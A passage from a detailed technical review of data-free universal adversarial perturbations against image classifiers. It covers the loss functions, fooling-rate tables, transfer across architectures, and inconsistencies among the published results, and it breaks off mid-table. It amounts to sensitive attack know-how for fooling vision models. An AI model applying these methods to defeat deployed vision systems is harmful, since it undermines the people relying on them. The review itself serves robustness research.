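Neither dominance nor growth with depth says why such a faint pattern gets a foothold in the first layers, where the photograph still prevails. An explanation from linear algebra does. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, start from the fact that a small change to the input of a layer has an almost linear effect:

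$$l_i(x+\delta) - l_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,\delta$$

$J_i(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each activation in layer $i$ changes when each pixel of the photograph $x$ changes slightly. A matrix like this stretches some perturbations far more than others. Among perturbations of a given size, one that points along the matrix's leading singular vector produces the largest response.

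To make the perturbation universal, they look for one $\delta$ that does this for a whole batch of photographs at once:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{x} \|J_i(x)\,\delta\|_q^q \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty = 10$$

The exponent $q$ sets how the changes in different units count. A large $q$ favours patterns that change a few units a great deal. For 64 photographs and an early layer of VGG-19, the combined matrix would fill about 30 terabytes, so the method never stores it. It starts from an arbitrary pattern, computes how that pattern would change the activations, and traces those changes back to the pixels. It then sets each pixel value to plus or minus the limit, according to the sign of the traced-back result, and repeats these steps until the pattern settles. Every value ends up at the limit, as the values in GD-UAP also tend to.

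With 64 photographs, the best perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the validation set, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With only 16 photographs, they could still fool VGG-19 on 56%. Layers near the input generally gave better perturbations than layers near the output.

The singular value, which measures how strongly the layer is stretched, was a poor guide to the fooling rate. On VGG-16, an early pooling layer had a singular value of 1,166 and a fooling rate of 52%, while a later convolutional layer had a singular value of 6,283 and a fooling rate of 50%. Khrulkov and Oseledets argue that the comparison works better between networks, because VGG-19 generally has larger singular values than VGG-16 and is easier to fool. But in all four layers for which they report values for both networks, VGG-16's is 1.5 to 2 times larger. A large disturbance in a layer therefore doesn't guarantee a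 changed label, and the argument from feature shifts has the same weakness.

They don't discuss methods that over-fire activations, but there is a natural connection. Near a blank input, $l_i(\delta)$ is approximately $l_i(0) + J_i(0)\,\delta$, so a perturbation that maximises a layer's activations without images is close to a singular vector of that layer's Jacobian at the blank input. The Jacobian at a photograph is different, but if the two share some of their most sensitive directions, the perturbation will partly carry over. This would explain why GD-UAP works without images and why it improves when Gaussian noise or real photographs replace the blank input. The explanation is an inference, and GD-UAP differs from the single-layer case because it combines many layers.

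The appearance of the perturbations also supports this explanation. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that their perturbations resemble visualizations of what a single unit in an early, edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet responds to. They suggest that networks of different designs all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise would disturb them all.

Results on newer networks are weaker. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, ran the same method with 256 photographs on nine networks, choosing the best layer and $q$ for each. The fooling rate ranged from 13.49% on EfficientNet-B3, barely above what random noise achieves on older classifiers, to 50.05% on ResNet-101. It was 26.01% on ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Attacking lower layers again worked best.

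Khrulkov and Oseledets found that the fooling rate on VGG-19 rose with $q$ up to about 5, but Kuvshinova and colleagues found that higher values did worse on most of the newer networks. Like a higher $q$, GD-UAP's L2 norm gives more weight to a few strongly firing units, so its advantage over the mean activation may not hold on newer networks.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations differ most clearly on labels. If the perturbation dominates, most photographs should receive the label that the network gives to the pattern alone. Neither the singular-vector account nor the growth of errors with depth gives a reason to expect this. Khrulkov and Oseledets's examples look more like confusion than dominance. With one perturbation, VGG-19 classified mashed potato as a flatworm, a flagpole as a letter opener and a coffee mug as a candle, with a confidence of between 20% and 40%. Three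 photographs prove little, but this perturbation fooled the network on 60% of images, compared with 97.4% for the brain-coral one. Dominance may occur with strong perturbations without explaining how weak ones work.

The explanations also differ about which layers matter. If errors accumulate, disturbing every layer, as GD-UAP does, should help. The singular-vector results suggest that targeting layers near the input works better.

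The layer-by-layer measurements suggest how the explanations could fit together. In the first few layers, the photograph still determines most of the response, so the perturbation is a small change and the linear approximation is reasonable. By the last layer, the shift is between 0.867 and 3.169 times the size of the clean features, which is far too large for that approximation. Plausibly, the pattern pushes the early layers in directions they are sensitive to, its effect grows through the later layers, and the strongest perturbations end up determining the label. None of these papers followed a single data-free perturbation through all of these stages, so the sequence remains a guess.

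Subtracting the perturbation from photographs instead of adding it could distinguish two of the explanations. If the perturbation acts as a singular vector of a layer, subtracting it should disturb that layer about as much as adding it, because a singular vector is defined only up to its sign. If it works as an image, its negative is a different image, so subtracting it should shift the network's predictions to a different set of labels or leave them unchanged.

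## What have later data-free methods changed?

GD-UAP computes its perturbation on a blank or noisy input by raising activations, which changes labels only indirectly. Later methods use inputs that look more like photographs, a different loss, or both. In 2025, Lee and colleagues compared eight data-free methods on five ILSVRC networks. The average white-box fooling rate was 70.88% for GD-UAP and 89.95% for their own method, PSP-UAP. Cosine-UAP had already achieved more than two thirds of that gain by 2021.

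### Images made from the network

A loss that flips labels needs inputs to which the network gives a confident label. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, made such inputs from the network itself. Their method, AAA, starts with an image of random noise, picks one of the 1,000 classes and changes the pixels to raise that class's score:

$$CI_c = \arg\max_x\ s_c(x)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ before the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising the probability directly gives poor images, because the optimiser can raise it by lowering the scores of the other classes. The image obtained by raising $s_c(x)$ instead, $CI_c$, is called a class impression. It doesn't look like a photograph, but it contains natural-looking patterns in many places and at many angles.

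During this optimisation, AAA rotates, rescales and crops the image and adds noise to it, so that the impression doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. It stops when the network's confidence reaches a random value between 55% and 99%, which makes some impressions easier to recognise than others. Ten impressions per class give 10,000 images, the same number that the original method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took from the training set.

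AAA then trains a generator, a small network that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation within the budget of 10. The training loss has two parts:

$$L = -\log\big(1 - p_c(x+\delta)\big) - \lambda \sum_{j \neq k} d\big(p(x+\delta_j),\, p(x+\delta_k)\big)$$

In the first part, $x$ is an impression, $c$ is the label the network gives it, and $p_c$ is the probability of that label. The loss falls as $p_c$ falls. The second part measures how differently the network responds to the same impression under two perturbations from the same batch. Without it, the generator could learn to return one strong perturbation for every input. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu gave both parts equal weight ($\lambda = 1$).

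AAA had an average fooling rate of 76.41% over six networks, compared with 56.58% for Fast Feature Fool and 84.67% for the original method with real images. On ResNet-152 it reached 60.72%, 23 percentage points above GD-UAP with the range prior. Real images had also helped GD-UAP most on that network, so attacking it seems to require inputs with some structure. However, AAA changed both the inputs and the loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

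Liu and colleagues point out that making impressions takes more work as the number of classes grows, and Lee and colleagues argue that the impressions fit the surrogate too closely, which hurts transfer. AAA also makes its images by maximising class scores, which any classifier has. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) applied a similar procedure to classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. A depth-estimation network has no class scores, so AAA can't craft a perturbation on one without a new way of making images.

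### Artificial images and a loss without labels

Zhang and colleagues dropped the synthesis step. Their method, Cosine-UAP, needs only an input and the scores that the network gives it, with and without the perturbation:

$$L(\delta) = \cos\big(s(x),\, s(x+\delta)\big) = \frac{s(x)\cdot s(x+\delta)}{\|s(x)\|_2\,\|s(x+\delta)\|_2}$$

The optimiser lowers this similarity, which pushes the perturbed scores away from the clean ones. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, so a perturbation that doubled all of them would not change it, whereas that kind of growth improves GD-UAP's loss.

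Zhang and colleagues used the random jigsaw images described earlier as $x$. They also ran the same loss on simpler inputs, making this one of the few tests that isolate the effect of the inputs. The table gives white-box fooling rates in per cent on the ILSVRC validation images.

| Input during the optimisation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average over five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 40.3 | 47.2 | 61.4 |
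| Gaussian noise | 48.7 | 49.9 | 67.9 |
| Flat images | 39.9 | 29.9 | 62.1 |
| Jigsaw images, one frequency | 78.6 | 62.9 | 79.4 |
| Jigsaw images, varied frequency | 87.6 | 65.4 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet training images | 90.5 | 90.2 | 94.2 |

Replacing Gaussian noise with jigsaw images adds 16 points on average and 39 on GoogLeNet. Jigsaw images still fall 25 points short of real photographs on ResNet-152, and 3 to 10 points short on the other four networks.

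The jigsaw perturbations fool slightly more images on average than the original method did with 10,000 training images (82.46%), but the original method was five years old and weak by later standards. With the cosine loss and only 32 real photographs, randomly rotated, cropped and flipped, Zhang and colleagues fooled VGG-16 and VGG-19 on 93.5% of images, compared with 89.48% and 86.81% using jigsaw images. Strictly data-free attacks therefore matter mainly when the attacker can't find even a few dozen suitable photographs.

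Cosine-UAP runs 1,000 steps in about a minute on one graphics card, but its perturbations are less effective at image sizes other than the one used to compute them. The perturbation for VGG-16, computed at 224 by 224 pixels, changed 89.48% of labels at that size and between 54% and 65% at four other sizes. Randomly resizing the perturbation during optimisation lowered the share to 86.16% at 224 by 224 pixels and raised it to between 62% and 72% at the other sizes.

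Data-free methods may not need image-like inputs. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) combines attacks on individual inputs with the search for a universal perturbation, and adds a term that ties the training inputs to one another. Its data-free version, AT-UAP-U, runs the individual attacks on random noise and averages 87.95% in Lee and colleagues' table, 20 points more than the cosine loss achieved on Gaussian noise. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that a stronger attack can make up for much of the disadvantage of training on noise.

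### Textures and patterns that need no optimisation

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called PD-UA in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation*, based on the idea that a perturbation works by making the network's output uncertain. They distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the network's weights, and they estimated it by how many units the perturbation activates. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input, and they represented it by a texture.

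For the epistemic part, PD-UA runs the perturbation through the network $T$ times, each time switching off a random set of filters, and adds up the logarithms of the remaining responses:

$$L(\delta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in S_{t,i}} \log \|l_{ij}(\delta)\|_2 \;+\; \rho\, L_{\text{texture}}(\delta)$$

$l_{ij}(\delta)$ is the response of filter $j$ in layer $i$, and $S_{t,i}$ is the set of filters left on in that layer during run $t$. The published formula instead multiplies each response by 0 or 1 inside the logarithm, which is undefined when the factor is 0. Switching filters off should stop the optimiser from repeatedly targeting filters that respond to the same thing.

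PD-UA takes one logarithm per filter instead of one per layer as in GD-UAP, so it favours perturbations that moderately activate many filters, while GD-UAP favours those that strongly activate a few.

The second term keeps the perturbation close to a fixed texture image. It compares their Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of filters respond together, regardless of position. The optimization also starts from this texture instead of random noise.

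The texture helped more than the new loss. On VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues list fooling rates of 45.47% for GD-UAP, 48.46% for what appears to be the uncertainty loss alone and 53.09% for the full PD-UA, all without the range prior. Liu, Ji and colleagues also started GD-UAP from the texture and reported an improvement of 18%. This is probably relative, because 18 points would put the result far above the full method. Even a relative gain of that size suggests that the starting point matters more than it seemed to in Fast Feature Fool, where a better one added only about two points.

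The texture fooled VGG-16 on 49% of the validation images with no optimisation, more than GD-UAP achieved on that network without a prior. VGG-16 also labelled the texture alone "honeycomb" with 100% confidence. This is odd for a pattern meant to represent uncertainty, and fits much better with the idea that the perturbation acts as a dominant image.

Zhang and colleagues used patterns that need neither gradients nor a network. When they added a checkerboard to photographs at a perturbation budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25 out of 255), eight classifiers averaged 25.3% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for uniform noise at the same budget. Accuracy with the checkerboard ranged from 2.3% on MobileNet v2 to 50.5% on SENet. Horizontal and vertical stripes also lowered accuracy, but by less.

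These figures are not fooling rates, and the perturbation budget is two and a half times the usual one, so they aren't directly comparable with the results for optimised perturbations. But they show that an attacker with no network at all can do much better than random noise by drawing a regular pattern.

### TRM-UAP: negative activations and shallow layers

Liu and colleagues returned to an activation-based loss in 2023 with TRM-UAP (truncated ratio maximisation). It changes GD-UAP's loss by including negative activations and leaving out the deeper layers. It also feeds the network artificial images that become more complex during optimisation.

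The loss uses the output of each convolution before the ReLU. GD-UAP measures activations after the ReLU, so a unit below zero contributes nothing to its loss or its gradient. TRM-UAP splits the output of layer $i$ into its positive values, $C_i^+$, and its negative values, $C_i^-$, and maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{l'} \log \|C_i^+(x+\delta)\|_2 \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{l''} \log \|C_i^-(x+\delta)\|_2$$

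where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the negative part, and $l'$ and $l''$ are the last layers that each part includes. With $\alpha = 1$ and the same layers in both parts, this is the logarithm of the ratio between the positive and the negative strength, multiplied over the layers.

In a layer with two units whose values are 3 and −4, the ratio of positive to negative magnitude is 3/4. If the perturbation moves the second unit from −4 to −1, the ratio rises to 3, but GD-UAP's loss doesn't change because the ReLU outputs zero in both cases. If the unit later crosses zero, the positive part of the loss then raises its value further.

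Liu and colleagues describe the benefit as small negative values turning into small positive ones. But the gradient on each negative value is proportional to its magnitude, so a unit at −0.1 gets only a tenth of the gradient that a unit at −1 gets. Units near zero may still be the ones that become positive, because they have the least distance to move.

Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet with and without the negative part, keeping the positive part the same. Including the negative part raised fooling rates by roughly 8 to 18 points.

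Liu and colleagues left out the deeper layers because earlier work had observed that the first layers of a convolutional network learn general features such as edges, while the last ones learn features specific to the training task. Disturbing general features should therefore work on more images and more networks. To test this, they varied the share of layers in each part of the loss in steps of 10%. Using only some of the layers gave the best white-box results, especially on the two deep networks. For ResNet-152, they kept the first 30% of the convolutional layers in the positive part and the first 20% in the negative part.

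On VGG-19, they also found that a perturbation optimised on some of the layers produced a larger total of positive activations than one optimised on all of them. This is surprising, since only the second was optimised for the activations of every layer. It suggests that including the deep layers makes the optimisation harder, in addition to any difference in how general their features are.

TRM-UAP's inputs are Gaussian noise and jigsaw images, presented in a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easy examples to hard ones. The method increases the spread of the noise and the number of changes in the jigsaw pattern over the course of the optimisation. It also smooths the edges between jigsaw pieces with a filter that averages neighbouring pixels. The loss at each step is the average over a set of these images. Liu and colleagues introduced the schedule because the optimisation has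 trouble converging when it starts with complicated patterns, but their published ablations cover only the negative part and the choice of layers, not the schedule.

GD-UAP is a special case of TRM-UAP's loss, with every layer in the positive part and none in the negative part.

### PSP-UAP: using the perturbation as its own training image

PSP-UAP, which stands for pseudo-semantic prior, starts from the finding that separate pieces of a perturbation can look like different objects to the network. Lee and colleagues use those pieces in place of photographs. One step works as follows:

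1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to an artificial image $z$ of the kind that TRM-UAP uses.
2. Cut ten random regions out of the result and enlarge each to the full input size. These crops, $x_1$ to $x_{10}$, play the part of photographs.
3. Add $\delta$ to each crop again, as an attacker would add it to a real image.
4. Choose a transformation at random: a rotation of up to 6 degrees, a rescaling by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or a shuffle of the four quarters of the image.
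5. Give each crop a weight that is larger the less the perturbation affects it.
6. Change $\delta$ so that the activations rise, clip it to the budget and go back to the first step.

The perturbation $\delta$ appears twice in every input, once enlarged as part of the scene and once at its normal scale as the attack. The scenes therefore change as $\delta$ changes.

The weight comes from comparing the network's output probabilities for the crop, $P_n$, with those for the same crop after adding the perturbation, $Q_n$:

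$$w_n = \frac{1}{D_{KL}(P_n \,\|\, Q_n)}$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A crop whose probabilities barely change gets a large weight. Before the comparison, PSP-UAP divides the scores by a temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

Lee and colleagues print the complete loss as

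$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{10}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log\Big(w_n\, \|A_i(T(x_n+\delta))\|_2\Big)$$

averaged over the artificial images. $A_i$ is the activation of layer $i$, $T$ is the chosen transformation and $l$ is the number of layers used.

This formula can't have produced the results. Because the weight is inside the logarithm, it only adds $\log w_n$ to the loss. If the optimiser treats the weight as a constant, this term has no effect on the gradient. If the optimiser differentiates the weight, the loss contains $+\log D_{KL}$, and lowering that term would reduce the change that the perturbation causes. The weight presumably multiplies the logarithm from outside, which fits the effect of reweighting in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

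They tested each part separately using perturbations computed on ResNet-152, and averaged the fooling rate over five networks, including ResNet-152 itself. Replacing random inputs with crops raised the rate, and adding reweighting and transformations to the crops raised it further. Applying transformations directly to noise lowered it, which supports the claim that rotating or shuffling an input helps only if the input has some content. Crops also improved GD-UAP and TRM-UAP. The gains were less consistent on other surrogates. Crops helped little on AlexNet, and reweighting without the other parts lowered some of the rates for perturbations from VGG-19 and Inception-v3.

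PSP-UAP achieves high fooling rates without using TRM-UAP's negative part. The two methods also keep different shares of the convolutional layers, counted from the input, as the table shows.

| Network | TRM-UAP, positive part | TRM-UAP, negative part | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 30% | 20% | 65% |
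| GoogLeNet | 60% | 70% | 55% |

Both methods drop layers on the two deep networks, but PSP-UAP keeps more than twice as many as TRM-UAP on ResNet-152, and it keeps all the layers on the VGG networks. On newer networks, Lee and colleagues kept 70% of layers for ResNet-50, 90% for DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v3-Large, and 20% for Inception-v3. No simple rule links these numbers to the depth or age of a network. "Shallow layers only" describes TRM-UAP on ResNet-152 fairly well, but not the best methods in general.

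### How the methods compare on ILSVRC

The table shows the white-box comparison from Lee and colleagues, with fooling rates in per cent at a budget of 10.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool (2017) | 80.92 | 47.10 | 43.62 | no figure | 56.44 | no figure |
| GD-UAP (2018) | 85.24 | 90.01 | 87.34 | 45.96 | 45.87 | 70.88 |
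| AAA (2018) | 89.04 | 71.59 | 72.84 | 60.72 | 75.28 | 73.89 |
| PD-UA (2019) | no figure | 70.69 | 64.98 | 46.39 | 67.12 | no figure |
| Cosine-UAP (2021) | 91.07 | 89.48 | 86.81 | 65.35 | 87.57 | 84.05 |
| AT-UAP-U (2022) | 96.66 | 94.50 | 92.85 | 73.15 | 82.60 | 87.95 |
| TRM-UAP (2023) | 93.53 | 94.30 | 91.35 | 67.46 | 85.32 | 86.39 |
| PSP-UAP (2025) | 91.77 | 96.26 | 94.65 | 85.65 | 81.43 | 89.95 |

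PSP-UAP's lead comes entirely from ResNet-152, where it is 12.5 points ahead of AT-UAP-U and 18 ahead of TRM-UAP. Over the other four networks, AT-UAP-U averages 91.65%, TRM-UAP 91.13% and PSP-UAP 91.03%. The methods have been about level on these older networks since 2022, with little room left to improve.

The difference between TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP is clearer on newer networks. Lee and colleagues ran both methods on four more networks, searching for the best TRM-UAP settings on each. PSP-UAP was 16 points ahead on DenseNet-121 (85.81% against 70.10%) and 17 on MobileNet-v3-Large (90.39% against 73.07%), but only four on ResNet-50 and one on Inception-v3. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022, PSP-UAP reached 86.57% and TRM-UAP reached 40.71%. Lee and colleagues were testing their own method, but this is still better evidence than the main table because one team ran both methods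 on the same networks.

PSP-UAP and TRM-UAP both fail on DeiT3, a transformer. Even with access to the network itself, PSP-UAP changed 9.54% of its labels and TRM-UAP 6.73%, about as many as random noise changes on the older classifiers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the methods having been developed for convolutional networks. The steady rise in the averages applies only to convolutional classifiers.

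### Why the published numbers are hard to compare

The rows in the main table come from experiments run at different times. The Fast Feature Fool and AAA figures are the original ones from 2017 and 2018, and their "AlexNet" column is really CaffeNet. The GD-UAP row is Liu and colleagues' re-run, which scored 27 points above the original on VGG-16 and 26 points below it on GoogLeNet. AAA is three points ahead of GD-UAP in the table, but the two methods were tested on different copies of the networks. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier table, which uses the original GD-UAP figures with the range prior, AAA is about nine points ahead.

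The PD-UA row mixes results from two versions of the method. Three of its figures are for the version with the range prior, but the 67.12% on GoogLeNet is for the version without it. The difference matters because on ResNet-152 the prior lowered PD-UA's fooling rate from 53.51% to 46.39%.

Cosine-UAP's results may help explain why GD-UAP scored so much lower on GoogLeNet in the re-run. With Gaussian noise as input, the cosine loss reached only 48.7% on GoogLeNet, close to GD-UAP's 45.87%, but did much better on VGG-16. Two teams using different losses therefore found the same pattern. The re-run may have been sound, and the GoogLeNet weights in common use by 2021 may resist perturbations computed on noise. If so, the older GoogLeNet figures for Fast Feature Fool and AAA would probably change too.

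Misprints add to the confusion. Liu and colleagues give a wrong average for GD-UAP, 64.65%. This is very close to 64.70%, the average of the original figures with the range prior, and may be left over from an earlier version of the table. AAA's rate on VGG-19 is 72.84% in one of its tables and 69.45% in another. The lower figure is also the rate at which the VGG-19 perturbation fools VGG-16, so it was probably copied from the wrong column.

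Running the published procedure does not always settle the matter either. For example, the condition for halving the perturbation in PSP-UAP's pseudo-code is the reverse of the one in TRM-UAP's. Li and colleagues link to code for AT-UAP in their abstract, but Lee and colleagues wrote that no code was public and left the method out of their tests on newer networks.

Chance differences between runs are small by comparison. The white-box rates of TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP mostly had standard deviations below one point across runs, and the largest was 2.1 points, for TRM-UAP on DenseNet-121. But consistent results don't show that a method finds the strongest perturbation it could. On MobileNet-v3-Large, TRM-UAP fooled 79.71% of images at a budget of 8 and 73.07% at a budget of 10. Any perturbation that fits within 8 also fits within 10, so the result at 10 was at least 6.6 points below what was possible.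 Many of the gaps between methods in the table are smaller than that.

### What data the methods still use

All of these methods need a trained network, and most also need something else, which the table lists for each method.

| Method | Inputs while computing the perturbation | Other images and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | None, or noise with the mean and range of the training data | 1,000 unrelated photographs to decide when to stop; same settings for every network |
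| AAA | 10,000 images synthesised from the network | Same generator design for every network |
| PD-UA | The perturbation alone | One texture image as starting point and reference |
| Cosine-UAP | Jigsaw images | A fixed number of steps |
| TRM-UAP | Gaussian noise and jigsaw images | A "surrogate dataset" to decide when to stop; three settings chosen per network |
| PSP-UAP | Artificial images and crops of the perturbation | A periodic fooling-rate test; share of layers and temperature chosen per network; settings chosen on ImageNet training images |

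By this measure, Cosine-UAP is the most self-contained of the later methods because it has no fooling-rate test, but its average is not among the highest. TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP both have such a test, but Liu and colleagues don't identify their surrogate dataset, and Lee and colleagues don't identify their test images. If those images came from ImageNet, the test would give the attacker information about the target's data. GD-UAP uses unrelated photographs to avoid this.

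The per-network settings raise the same question. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 random images from the ImageNet training set to choose the transformations and the number of crops. The temperature hardly matters, since fixing it at 4 for every network lowers PSP-UAP's white-box average only from 89.95% to 89.49%. The share of layers is a bigger concern, because it ranges from 20% to 100% and an attacker can't guess it from the architecture. An attacker could probably choose it with unrelated photographs instead, by counting changed labels as GD-UAP does, but neither team tested that.

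Later work has also used artificial images against models other than classifiers. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses TRM-UAP's smoothed jigsaw images and its curriculum to compute one perturbation against diffusion models, which generate or edit pictures by removing noise step by step. The perturbation is meant to stop such a model from editing the picture it is added to. Jigsaw images replace the training photographs, but the attack is targeted, so the user must still supply a target image and a matching text prompt, towards which the perturbation steers the model.

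## How far does fooling fall on a different architecture?

An attacker who doesn't know the target network's architecture has to compute the perturbation on another network, the surrogate, and rely on transfer. In most published transfer tests, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same ILSVRC photographs and differ only in architecture.

Mopuri and Garg were the first to measure this transfer for a data-free method. They computed a Fast Feature Fool perturbation on each of five networks and added it, unchanged, to the validation images for the other four. The fooling rate averaged 61.93% on the network used to compute the perturbation and 41.31% on the others. A year later, Mopuri and colleagues repeated the test on six networks using GD-UAP with the range prior, and the averages were 69.24% and 45.13%.

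Random noise within the same budget changes 10.3% of labels on average on these six networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar rate, 10%, for random vectors with an L2 norm of 2,000. The black-box fooling rates are roughly four times as high. Subtracting the noise rate gives a crude measure of how much of a perturbation's effect carries over to another network, about 60% for Fast Feature Fool and 59% for GD-UAP. GD-UAP was therefore stronger but transferred no better.

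The shared photographs probably help transfer. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that published attacks rely on knowledge a real attacker would lack, such as the target's training set and number of classes. They found that this knowledge makes transfer look better than it is.

### GD-UAP, network by network

The table gives GD-UAP's fooling rates in per cent, with the range prior. Rows are surrogates and columns are targets. White-box rates are in bold, and the last column averages the rates on the other five targets.

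| Surrogate | CaffeNet | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Black-box average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | **87.02** | 65.97 | 49.40 | 50.46 | 49.92 | 38.57 | 50.86 |
| VGG-F | 59.89 | **91.91** | 52.24 | 51.65 | 50.63 | 40.72 | 51.03 |
| GoogLeNet | 44.70 | 46.09 | **71.44** | 37.95 | 37.90 | 34.56 | 40.24 |
| VGG-16 | 50.05 | 55.66 | 46.59 | **63.08** | 56.04 | 36.84 | 49.04 |
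| VGG-19 | 49.11 | 53.45 | 40.90 | 55.73 | **64.67** | 35.81 | 47.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 38.41 | 37.20 | 33.22 | 27.76 | 26.52 | **37.3** | 32.62 |
| Random noise | 12.9 | 12.62 | 10.29 | 8.62 | 8.40 | 8.99 | |

The four highest black-box rates come from two pairs of similar networks. VGG-F, despite its name, is a small network much like CaffeNet, and the rates between those two are 65.97% and 59.89%. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and the rates between them are 56.04% and 55.73%. A similar surrogate gives only a modest advantage. On VGG-19, the VGG-16 perturbation's fooling rate is about five percentage points higher than the VGG-F perturbation's.

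ResNet-152 is the exception, because knowing its weights gains the attacker nothing. Its own perturbation changes 37.3% of its labels, and the five perturbations from other networks also average 37.30%. Two of them, from CaffeNet and VGG-F, do better than its own. Mopuri and colleagues describe white-box attacks as an upper bound on the achievable fooling, but that holds only for the best possible perturbation, and GD-UAP finds a poor one on ResNet-152. That perturbation is also the worst at fooling other networks, although even its lowest rate, 26.52% on VGG-19, is three times that of random noise.

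A network with a high white-box fooling rate isn't necessarily a good surrogate. GoogLeNet's perturbation fools GoogLeNet more often than VGG-16's fools VGG-16, but it transfers nine points worse. With Fast Feature Fool, GoogLeNet had been the best of the five surrogates, averaging 44.41% on the other networks. The ranking changed even though the two methods come from the same laboratory and use similar losses, so the best surrogate for one method may not be the best for another.

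### The older networks in 2025

Lee and colleagues tested PSP-UAP in the same way on five ILSVRC networks, again at a budget of 10.

| Surrogate | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Black-box average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | **91.77** | 76.56 | 74.07 | 49.20 | 66.00 | 66.46 |
| VGG-16 | 50.40 | **96.26** | 92.60 | 74.10 | 64.89 | 70.50 |
| VGG-19 | 48.93 | 94.55 | **94.65** | 67.13 | 58.83 | 67.36 |
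| ResNet-152 | 58.82 | 88.59 | 87.35 | **85.65** | 76.00 | 77.69 |
| GoogLeNet | 65.22 | 78.43 | 79.26 | 57.63 | **81.43** | 70.14 |

PSP-UAP's average fooling rate falls from 89.95% white-box to 70.43% black-box. GD-UAP's original figures for the same five designs, counting CaffeNet as AlexNet, fall from 64.70% to 42.02%. If the old noise rates still hold for these copies of the networks, about three quarters of PSP-UAP's effect carries over to a different architecture, compared with three fifths of GD-UAP's. Some of PSP-UAP's 28-point lead in black-box fooling may come from differences in software and trained weights, since GD-UAP's white-box rates on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet changed by more than 25 points when Liu and colleagues re-ran it.

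The fooling rate barely drops between VGG-16 and VGG-19. The VGG-19 perturbation fools VGG-16 on 94.55% of images and VGG-19 itself on 94.65%. AlexNet is now the hardest target, with perturbations from the other four surrogates fooling it on an average of 55.84% of images. ResNet-152 is now the best surrogate, whereas it was the worst with GD-UAP.

Perturbations transfer best within a family among the VGG networks and the small networks in the older table, but not among the ResNet or Inception networks. Lee and colleagues found that perturbations computed on ResNet-50 changed 60.90% of labels on ResNet-152, while those from VGG-16 and VGG-19 changed 74.10% and 67.13%. GoogLeNet is the first Inception network, but the perturbation from Inception-v3 fools it less often (65.24%) than those from ResNet-152 (76.00%) or DenseNet-121 (72.82%).

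### Which way round the TRM-UAP table reads

Comparing PSP-UAP with TRM-UAP requires settling a contradiction between two papers. Liu and colleagues state, in both the caption and the text, that the rows of their transfer table are targets and the columns are surrogates. Lee and colleagues reprint the same numbers with the rows as surrogates. The two readings give very different results for some pairs. For example, the fooling rate from ResNet-152 to AlexNet is 53.56% if rows are surrogates and 27.31% if they are targets.

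Two checks favour Lee and colleagues. In a separate test, they computed a TRM-UAP perturbation on ResNet-152 and JPEG-compressed the perturbed images before showing them to the target. The fooling rate on AlexNet was 53.57%, almost exactly the uncompressed rate if the table's rows are surrogates. If the rows were targets, JPEG compression would have doubled the perturbation's effect, although it normally weakens perturbations.

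The second check uses data-dependent attacks. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports transfer rates from AlexNet for six methods, each run on two sizes of training set. In all twelve cases, VGG-16 is the easiest of the four other targets to fool and ResNet-152 is the hardest. TRM-UAP's figures follow this order if the rows of its table are surrogates. If the rows are targets, AlexNet's perturbation would fool ResNet-152 more often than VGG-16, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

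### Do training images help transfer?

The table compares the data-free methods with two that use ILSVRC training images. SGA-UAP combines gradients over small batches of those images. AT-UAP-S is the version of Li and colleagues' AT-UAP that trains on images instead of random noise. Lee and colleagues include the white-box rate in the average for each surrogate, which favours the methods that use images, since these nearly always do best on their own surrogate. The table leaves the white-box rate out of the averages and gives it separately in the last row.

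| Surrogate | AT-UAP-U, no images | TRM-UAP, no images | PSP-UAP, no images | SGA-UAP, images | AT-UAP-S, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.30 | 44.30 | 66.46 | 53.21 | 50.20 |
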